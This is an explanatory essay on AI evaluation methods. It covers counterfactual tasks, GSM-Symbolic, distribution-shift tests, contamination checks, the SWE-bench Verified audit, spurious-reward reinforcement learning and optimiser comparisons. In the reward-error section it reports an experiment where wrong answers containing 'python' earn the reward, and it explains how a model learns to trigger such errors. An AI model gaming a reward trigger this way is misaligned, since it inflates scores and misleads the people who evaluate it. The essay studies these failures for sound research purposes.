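A counterfactual task keeps the test item the same and changes the conditions under which it is answered. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output under conditions w. They keep f and x and replace the usual w with another. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base ten and 83 in base nine, but the procedure, adding columns and carrying, is the same. Their other tasks include running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions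 from one, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

A model might fail such a task just because it overlooked the instruction, so Wu and colleagues pair each task with a simpler one under the same conditions. For base nine, the simpler task is to give the next number, so 18 should be followed by 20. Sums without a carry are a separate problem, because they have the same answer in base nine and base ten, as in 21 + 34 = 55. They make up about 24% of random two-digit sums in base nine, so a model that ignored the base could still score about 24% unless the tester leaves them out.

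Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 mostly did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. This conclusion assumes that both versions of a task are equally hard. They chose the number bases with this in mind, but equal difficulty is harder to establish for a task such as drawing an object upside down.

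### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The answer changes, but the steps to reach it stay the same. Another test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five.

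They tested 25 models. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. They also suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into that data.

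The drops in the third column are weaker evidence than they look. Gemma2-9b-it answered only 100 original questions, so its score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its score on the new versions. A statistical reply, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, takes this uncertainty into account and finds that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact. They now accept that their results would not be significant under the reply's assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

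Two of the four significant differences also depend on figures that look like copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions of the questions for Gemma-7b as for its instruction-tuned counterpart. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its counterpart, although the two pairs were 17 and 13 points apart on the original questions.

The reply's test for single models has a weakness of its own. It treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, although every new question has an original partner. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a regression that keeps the partners together:

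logit P(correct) = b₀ + b₁ · variant + u_template

Here *variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_template adjusts for the difficulty of each template. The coefficient b₁ therefore measures the difference between original and new questions after accounting for template difficulty. It was significant for eight of the 20 models, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Gemma-7b was not one of them, which supports the suspicion about its earlier figure.

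Even if a drop is real, harder arithmetic may explain it, because the new numbers were also larger. One original question involves 62 toys, but its template only allows totals from 100 to 500. For this template, ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's overall 5.9-point drop, though the estimate covers only one template.

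Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range of the numbers had not increased significantly. They also found that Gemma2-9B was nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. But Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. When they added number size to the regression, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

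They argue that arithmetic errors should not count as reasoning errors. This is reasonable, but the two are hard to separate. Długosz and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger numbers also led models to choose wrong steps, so adjusting for number size may remove some reasoning errors too.

The drop on GSM-NoOp was significant for every model, so the statistical objections don't undermine it. The dispute is over which answer is correct, since someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want the reader to leave them out of the count.

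*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and kept the 117 that it judged irrelevant. One clause it removed gave last month's sale price, which a reader might take for the current price. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

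Improvement in newer models doesn't fully explain this result, because GPT-4o was in the original study and its drop also disappeared. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain much of the 2024 result. But with 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could go unnoticed. A second model sorted the same clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for the first. The drops were again close to zero, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the sorting is. A language model may also remove the clauses that mislead language models, which would make the remaining questions too easy. Having people sort the clauses would avoid this.

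There is no good evidence that a clearly irrelevant clause causes a large drop in recent models' scores on school arithmetic. We can learn little more about these models from the benchmark, because they already score around 95% on the ordinary questions, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

### One shift at a time

GSM-Symbolic compares models on variants of one task. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods for making image classifiers robust, and trained more than 85,000 models to do so. They describe each image x by a list of attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, such as shape and colour, and write

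p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

A shift changes the first factor, how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not the second factor, what an image looks like given its attributes. Every combination is equally common in the test data, and the training data differ from this in one of three ways. In the examples, the task is to name a shape regardless of its colour.

| Shift | Training data | Best methods overall |
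|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most hearts are red and most ellipses are blue | CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with another value of an attribute, such as a new colour |
| Low-data drift | Few red shapes of any kind | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data | No red shapes | Pretraining on ImageNet; the standard crops and flips used for ImageNet |

Wiles and colleagues used six data sets and five random seeds, and varied the number of wrong labels and the amount of training data. No method was best in every case. With unseen data, pretraining worked best on the simple synthetic images, but other methods did better on Camelyon17's tumour slides and on wildlife photos. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two synthetic data sets but harmful on the tumour slides.

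Even swapping the label and the changed attribute could alter a result. Every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour and the test contained new shapes, but not all did when the task was to name the shape and the test contained new colours. A claim of robustness based on such a test should therefore specify both the task and the changed feature.

How well these tests isolate a feature also depends on the attribute they change. Colour is a single visible property, but the attribute for the tumour slides is the hospital, which combines staining, scanner and patients. If accuracy falls at an unseen hospital, any of these could be the cause, even though the experimenters controlled which hospitals were in the training data.

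A shift can also vary by degree. *Control+Shift* uses an image generator to make training and test sets that overlap to different degrees. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, although people could hardly see a difference between the images. Doubling the training data barely changed this. Such a test measures how quickly accuracy falls, but it can't identify the feature responsible, because the experimenters vary the generator's internal coordinates rather than a named property.

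### What natural and targeted tests each establish

| | Targeted test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| A drop shows that | The model depends on the changed feature | The model does worse in the new setting |
| A drop leaves open | How often that feature changes in use | Which of the changes caused it |
| No drop shows that | The model copes with this change on these items | The model copes with this setting as a whole |
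| No drop leaves open | Whether other features matter | Whether a shortcut happened to keep working |

Suppose a hospital takes X-rays of bedridden patients with a portable scanner, which prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. These patients have pneumonia more often than others, so a pneumonia detector could use the mark as a shortcut. Testers add or erase the mark on 1,000 images and count how many the detector gets right both before and after the edit. They also test the detector at a second hospital. The results of the two tests can disagree.

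| | Accuracy at the first hospital | Pairs with both versions right | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 89% | 76% |
| Detector B | 90% | 60% | 89% |

Detector A passes the targeted test because it doesn't use the mark. It fails the natural test because the second hospital's scanner produces darker images, and nobody had tested how brightness affects the detector. Detector B relies on the mark, so it fails the targeted test. It still passes the natural one because doctors at the second hospital also use the portable scanner for the sickest patients. If that hospital started using the portable scanner for everyone, detector B would raise many false alarms.

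The expected loss of accuracy from a shortcut is roughly the share of cases in which the feature becomes misleading, multiplied by the accuracy lost in those cases. Detector B lost about 30 percentage points in the targeted test, so its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points if the mark became misleading on 2% of images, and by about 12 points if it became misleading on 40%. Estimating that share requires data from the hospital.

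The two tests therefore work best together, with a natural test first and then a targeted test of each suspected cause. After fixing a cause, the developer should repeat the natural test, because robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to natural ones.

### Unnatural edits and selected results

An edit may change the chosen feature and also make the item harder or less natural, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did. A human baseline helps to measure this side effect. For four of their data sets, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each, and nobody answered items they had edited. On film reviews, people's scores dropped by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so harder items can't explain the model's drop. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a passage refers to, people's scores dropped by 6.8 points and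 the model's by 15.1. Almost half of the model's drop on Quoref may come from harder or less clear questions.

An edit may also leave a flaw that people don't notice but that affects the model. For example, erasing the mark from an X-ray could leave a faint smudge, which might change the detector's output. To check for this, the testers can make a control edit, erasing a patch of the same size from an empty corner, and see whether the output changes.

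Another objection is that a tester who tries enough edits will eventually find an apparent weakness by chance. With 20 independent probes at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The largest measured drop also tends to exaggerate the true effect.

Selection also affects follow-up tests. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts on the eight models whose drop was significant with the original prompt. For five of these models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts, which they interpret as partial reliance on familiar patterns. But choosing models for their significant drops favours those whose drops were enlarged by chance, so some drops would have shrunk with any new prompt. Długosz and colleagues say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

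Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the list of probes in advance and confirming any weakness on fresh items. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the makers of a data set list the phenomena it should cover before they edit anything, and that they write the edits without looking at a model's answers. A tester who wants to search for weaknesses can run 20 probes with 50 pairs each, choose the one with the largest drop, then write 200 new pairs for that probe and count only the score on those new pairs as evidence.

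Generating new items from a template takes almost no time. For most of Gardner and colleagues' data sets, writing an edit by hand took one to three minutes, so 200 new pairs would take between three and ten hours. Parsing edits took about 15 minutes each, so 200 pairs would take about 50 hours.

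## Checking for contaminated data

Freshly written items also help when the old items, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data, which would make the score overstate the capability. *Contamination* often refers to this problem. It can also mean that the training data contain errors or spurious signals, and researchers then test whether the model still learns the capability. Looking for leaked items usually requires only a finished model, whereas measuring the effect of errors requires training the model again.

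### Looking for leaked test items

| Check | Sign of a leak | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training documents share long runs of words with test items | Paraphrases, translations, and answers discussed without the question |
| Completing an item from its opening | The model produces the rest word for word | Items the model learned in other words, or can't recite |
| Items dated after training | Scores are lower on newer items | Whether the newer items are simply harder |
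| A freshly written twin of the benchmark | Scores are lower on the twin | Leaks that don't raise the score |

Developers commonly delete training documents that overlap too much with a benchmark, and some also compare texts by meaning, which can catch paraphrases. Outsiders who lack the training data can't use either method. Both methods would also miss composition equivalence between training and test items.

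Researchers can check for contamination with access only to the model by asking it to complete benchmark items. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
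| AIME 2024, a competition paper | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From the truncated text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems but only 2.0% of problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. This gap is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the model's training data.

The length of the opening affects the result. Given the first 80% of each question, all three models completed 4–5% of LiveMathBench, presumably because the end of a question is often predictable. A tester should therefore also run the check on questions that the model can't have seen, and subtract that completion rate from the rate on the benchmark being tested.

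A model's failure to complete test items is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. The model may have learned a solution from a page that never quoted the question, and later training may hide the traces. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines detection before and after reinforcement learning and, as its title indicates, describes it as unreliable for reasoning models.

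Testers can avoid having to detect contamination by using items dated after all of the model's training, including any finetuning. However, a new item can be an old one with different numbers. And if the model scores lower on the new items, the tester still has to show that they are no harder than the old ones before attributing the drop to contamination.

### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

The twin design deals with difficulty directly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews, and the team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

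Three checks tested how well the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. ImageNetV2 probably matched the original ImageNet less closely than the new problems matched GSM8K.

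Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. A model with a gap could still do more than recite answers. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its new problems.

A model may also show no gap even if test items leaked into its training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone, and think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. A twin therefore measures how much a score is inflated but can't establish whether the model was exposed to the items.

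A gap does not prove exposure either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model has trained on that text. Its correlation with the gap was only 0.36 (the paper gives this figure both as the correlation and as its square). Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. It was trained using a second model that scored its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also produce a gap by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

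All this is now history, because the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, and its changes must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported two separate defects in the benchmark, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

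One defect is in the tests. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention, and 5.1% have other faults. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 84%.

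The other defect is that models have seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 was given the original repair and tried to get the other model to reproduce it. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the repair or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID number.

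Faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the benchmark raises them, so the two should not be combined in one figure. But a faulty test can also help detect exposure, because a model that passes it probably has information from outside the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the software release that introduced it.

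OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming ability. Its evidence is a reason to distrust the scores but doesn't fully support that conclusion, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had seen or how much this raised its score. OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks using the same procedure. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

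### Correcting a score for leaked items

When a tester knows which items leaked, the simplest remedy is to score only the others. If only the totals are available, the same figure follows from

s = f · a + (1 − f) · c, and so c = (s − f · a) / (1 − f)

If a share f of the test items leaked, the accuracy on the clean items is c = (s − f × a) / (1 − f), where s is the overall accuracy and a is the accuracy on the leaked items. Suppose a model scores 80% overall, a quarter of the items leaked, and the model answers 98% of the leaked items correctly. Then c = (0.80 − 0.25 × 0.98) / 0.75 = 74%.

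The result depends heavily on f. With the same 80% and 98%, clean accuracy would be 78% if a tenth of the items had leaked and 62% if half had. If a detection method misses some leaked items, they count as clean and make c too high.

The correction also doesn't show that the leak added six points, because leaked items may be older and easier than the rest. If the model would have got 90% of them right without seeing them, its overall score without the leak would be 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 74% = 78%, and the leak would have added only two points. This score can be estimated with a twin that matches the whole benchmark, but not with the formula.

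### Training with a known share of errors

To find out whether a capability survives errors in the training data, an experimenter can borrow the dose-response design from medicine.

1. Define the error precisely, for example a wrong final answer, or a word that appears whenever the answer is "yes".
2. Make versions of the training set in which 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the examples contain the error. Corrupt existing examples instead of adding new ones, so that all versions have the same size, and let each larger dose include the smaller one.
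3. Train on each version with the same set of seeds. Four doses and five seeds make 20 runs.
4. Test all the models on fresh items with correct answers. For a spurious signal, include items where the signal is absent or misleading.
5. Add a control in which the 20% is deleted instead of corrupted. If this model does equally badly, the errors did no harm beyond the loss of good examples.

Detecting the effect of a small dose takes many runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A one-point loss at the 1% dose would be too small to distinguish from noise.

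Most of the recent results of this kind come from reinforcement learning, where the error is a reward for a wrong answer or none for a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn the reward and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that don't, the useful part of the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

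Reversing 40% of the rewards at random gives J = 0.2, so theory predicts learning at about a fifth of the normal speed. At 50% the rewards carry no information, and above that the model learns the wrong thing. The table lists results from Lv et al., Plesner et al., Zhu et al. and Egashira et al., as reported by Gupta and Joshi.

| Experiment | Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lv | Reversed for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors; Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% |
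| Plesner | Reversed for all answers to a question, or for single answers | Within 2 points of the clean run at up to 15% of questions; a loss of 3.0–4.7 points at 10% of single answers |
| Zhu | The model's own wrong answers used as the answer key | Steady decline, reaching 9 points on MATH-500 when every label was wrong |
| Egashira | Wrong answers earn the reward if they contain "python" | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% without errors |

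Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. An error that the model can learn to trigger can destroy the capability, sometimes even if it is rare at the start, because each reward makes the model trigger it more often. A dose-response experiment with random errors therefore can't show that a training method tolerates systematic ones.

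Two of these results also depend on MATH-500, which Qwen models can partly recite. If a model recovers memorised answers during training, it will seem to tolerate errors that would have stopped it from learning anything new. This makes Zhu's loss of only 9 points with an entirely wrong answer key hard to interpret, and it is why the fourth step uses fresh items.

### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

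The extreme dose is a reward that carries no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the reward rule. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

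| Which answers earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Reward probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, and only a probability of zero gave no gain.

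The gains were largely absent in other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, whose training data are public, mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards, though OLMo2 improved a great deal with correct ones. Even within the Qwen family, the general-purpose models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct labels, which likewise worked on Qwen but often failed on other models.

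Anyone judging a new training method should ask for a control run with random rewards, because on this model and benchmark a 20-point gain is no larger than the gain from random rewards. The method's gain also needs to appear in a second model family.

### Memorised answers or habits from pretraining

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so whatever improved the score must have been in the model already. It could have been the answers themselves, or a useful method that the model used only some of the time.

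Wu and colleagues argue that the gains come from memorised answers. They repeated the experiment on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which cannot have leaked into the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards it improved unstably and at best marginally, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues' own results on competition exams also support this explanation. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, spurious and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each exam has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

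The arithmetic experiment changed the reward and the type of problem as well as the risk of a leak. The answers were long decimals, so Wu and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long calculations. Random rewards failed in this experiment, as the leak explanation predicts, but that doesn't rule out a habit as the explanation.

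Shao and colleagues identified one such habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, this increase alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain. The estimate may be too high, because the model may have used code mainly on problems that suited it.

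They then induced the habit without any training by making each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. The model's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. Penalising code during training removed the benefit of the format reward but not the benefit of rewarding wrong answers, so code can't be the only habit involved.

Random rewards can strengthen some behaviours even though the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Wu and colleagues work through an example with a limit of 20%. Under random rewards, the net effect of clipping is to push a token's probability back once it has moved beyond the limit. A token that starts at 0.5 is pushed up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6, and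 the two effects roughly cancel. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping can only push this token up, so likely tokens become likelier still.

This mechanism fits both explanations, since a memorised answer and an ingrained habit both consist of likely tokens, but it is disputed. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no comparable gain in 650 steps, though some runs with other seeds improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause and argues that random rewards do less damage to models that are already accurate.

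*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps to explain why earlier work found clear accuracy gains from random rewards only for Qwen. In the 2025 paper, random rewards made the outputs of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models less varied. Random rewards seem to concentrate models in general on their most likely behaviour, which helps only when that behaviour is good.

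*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the networks' internals and reports that training with such rewards activates memorised shortcuts. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Adopting a better habit would also turn some wrong answers into right ones, so this evidence can't distinguish better habits from memorisation.

The best evidence that a leak isn't the whole explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They applied random rewards to saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. For the version from the end of the main pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. The developers then switched to more selective, task-focused data, and a version from early in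 that stage gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Recall of test items can't explain gains on newly generated problems, though the new data may have included many problems of the same type.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The training text contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so the gain must have come from a way of working that the instruction triggered.

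These gains vary widely between runs and between versions. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four account for most of the gain. Across 12 versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. An experimenter who tried one version with one seed could have reported either a large benefit or none.

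Habits from pretraining are therefore enough to produce gains from random rewards, without any leaked test items. It is still unclear how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 came from habits, because that model had the habit and its training data also contained leaked test items. One test would be to compare the gains on MATH-500 problems that the model can complete from their opening with the gains on those it can't. If the model had memorised the answers, most of the gain should be in the first group. A new set of problems similar to those in MATH-500 would be a stronger test, since failing to complete a problem doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data.

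## Replacing the optimiser

An experimenter can keep the training data unchanged and replace the optimiser, for example by retraining the model with Muon instead of AdamW, and then repeat the tests on new task combinations and shifted data. If the capability disappears, it depended on the optimiser as well as on the data and the architecture.

### Why equal training loss can hide a difference

Two optimisers can produce models that fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 give zero loss. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1:2, because that is the ratio of their gradients, and stops at (1, 2). An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam roughly does, changes both weights equally and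 stops at (1.67, 1.67). For the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.67. Further training would not bring the predictions closer, because both models already have zero loss.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the same happens in neural networks, where different optimisers follow different paths and can end in different minima of the loss. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser helps to determine which of them training can reach. Recurrent networks, for example, can in theory carry out any computation, but gradient-based training may never find the weights for some computations. This is a position paper with a few small illustrative experiments, so it shows that the optimiser can matter but not how much it matters in large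 models.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that a network exists that can apply five functions in a single pass, but their training did not produce one. Training again with another optimiser would help to show whether the failure was specific to the original optimiser.

### The update rules

Let Wₜ be one of the network's weight matrices at step t, Gₜ the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and η the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient:

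Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηGₜ

Adam divides its running average of the gradient, Mₜ, by the root of its running average of the squared gradient, Sₜ:

Mₜ = β₁Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Gₜ

Sₜ = β₂Sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Gₜ²

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · M̂ₜ / (√Ŝₜ + ε)

The squaring, root and division apply to each entry separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

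Muon averages the gradient too, but then treats it as a whole matrix:

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ = UΣVᵀ

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηUVᵀ

The singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and lists their strengths, the singular values, in Σ. Muon drops Σ, so every direction gets the same strength. An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

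The three rules already differ on the first step. Suppose the gradient is the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. The table omits the learning rate and the minus sign.

| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Change in output for the input (1, 1) | Change in output for the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
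| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

SGD learns the stronger pattern three times as fast as the weaker one, and Muon learns both equally fast. Adam learns only the stronger one here, but this depends on the gradient matrix. If its rows were (3, 0) and (0, 1), Adam and Muon would take the same first step.

Muon works only on matrices, and experimenters usually train the embeddings and the output layer with another optimiser. Such a "Muon" run uses two optimisers, so a published test should name both.

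### A fair comparison

1. Give every optimiser the same data in the same order, the same architecture, and the same seeds and starting values.
2. Tune each optimiser separately, with an equal budget of trial runs. Include the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
3. Choose the settings by in-distribution validation loss, not by the shifted tests.
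4. Train the final models to the end of their learning-rate schedule, with enough seeds to measure the noise floor.
5. Compare the models in-distribution, both after equal training and at equal loss.
6. Run the shifted tests on the models from both comparisons.

Many published comparisons have gone wrong at the second step. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) examined claims that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They tested eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped.

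Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For the largest model with the most data, the advantage of Muon and of Soap, another matrix-based optimiser, shrank to about 1.1 times. AdamW would train that model on about 192 billion tokens (1.2 billion parameters × 20 tokens per parameter × 8). An optimiser 1.1 times as fast would need about 17 billion fewer tokens, compared with 96 billion fewer for one twice as fast. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for the largest model from smaller ones, so the 1.1 figure is less certain than those for the smaller models.

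Even similar optimisers need different settings, so using the same settings for all of them does not make a comparison fair. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Batch size can also change the ranking. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found in a benchmark that two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this result largely to the benchmark's smaller batches. Its most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while the runs by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

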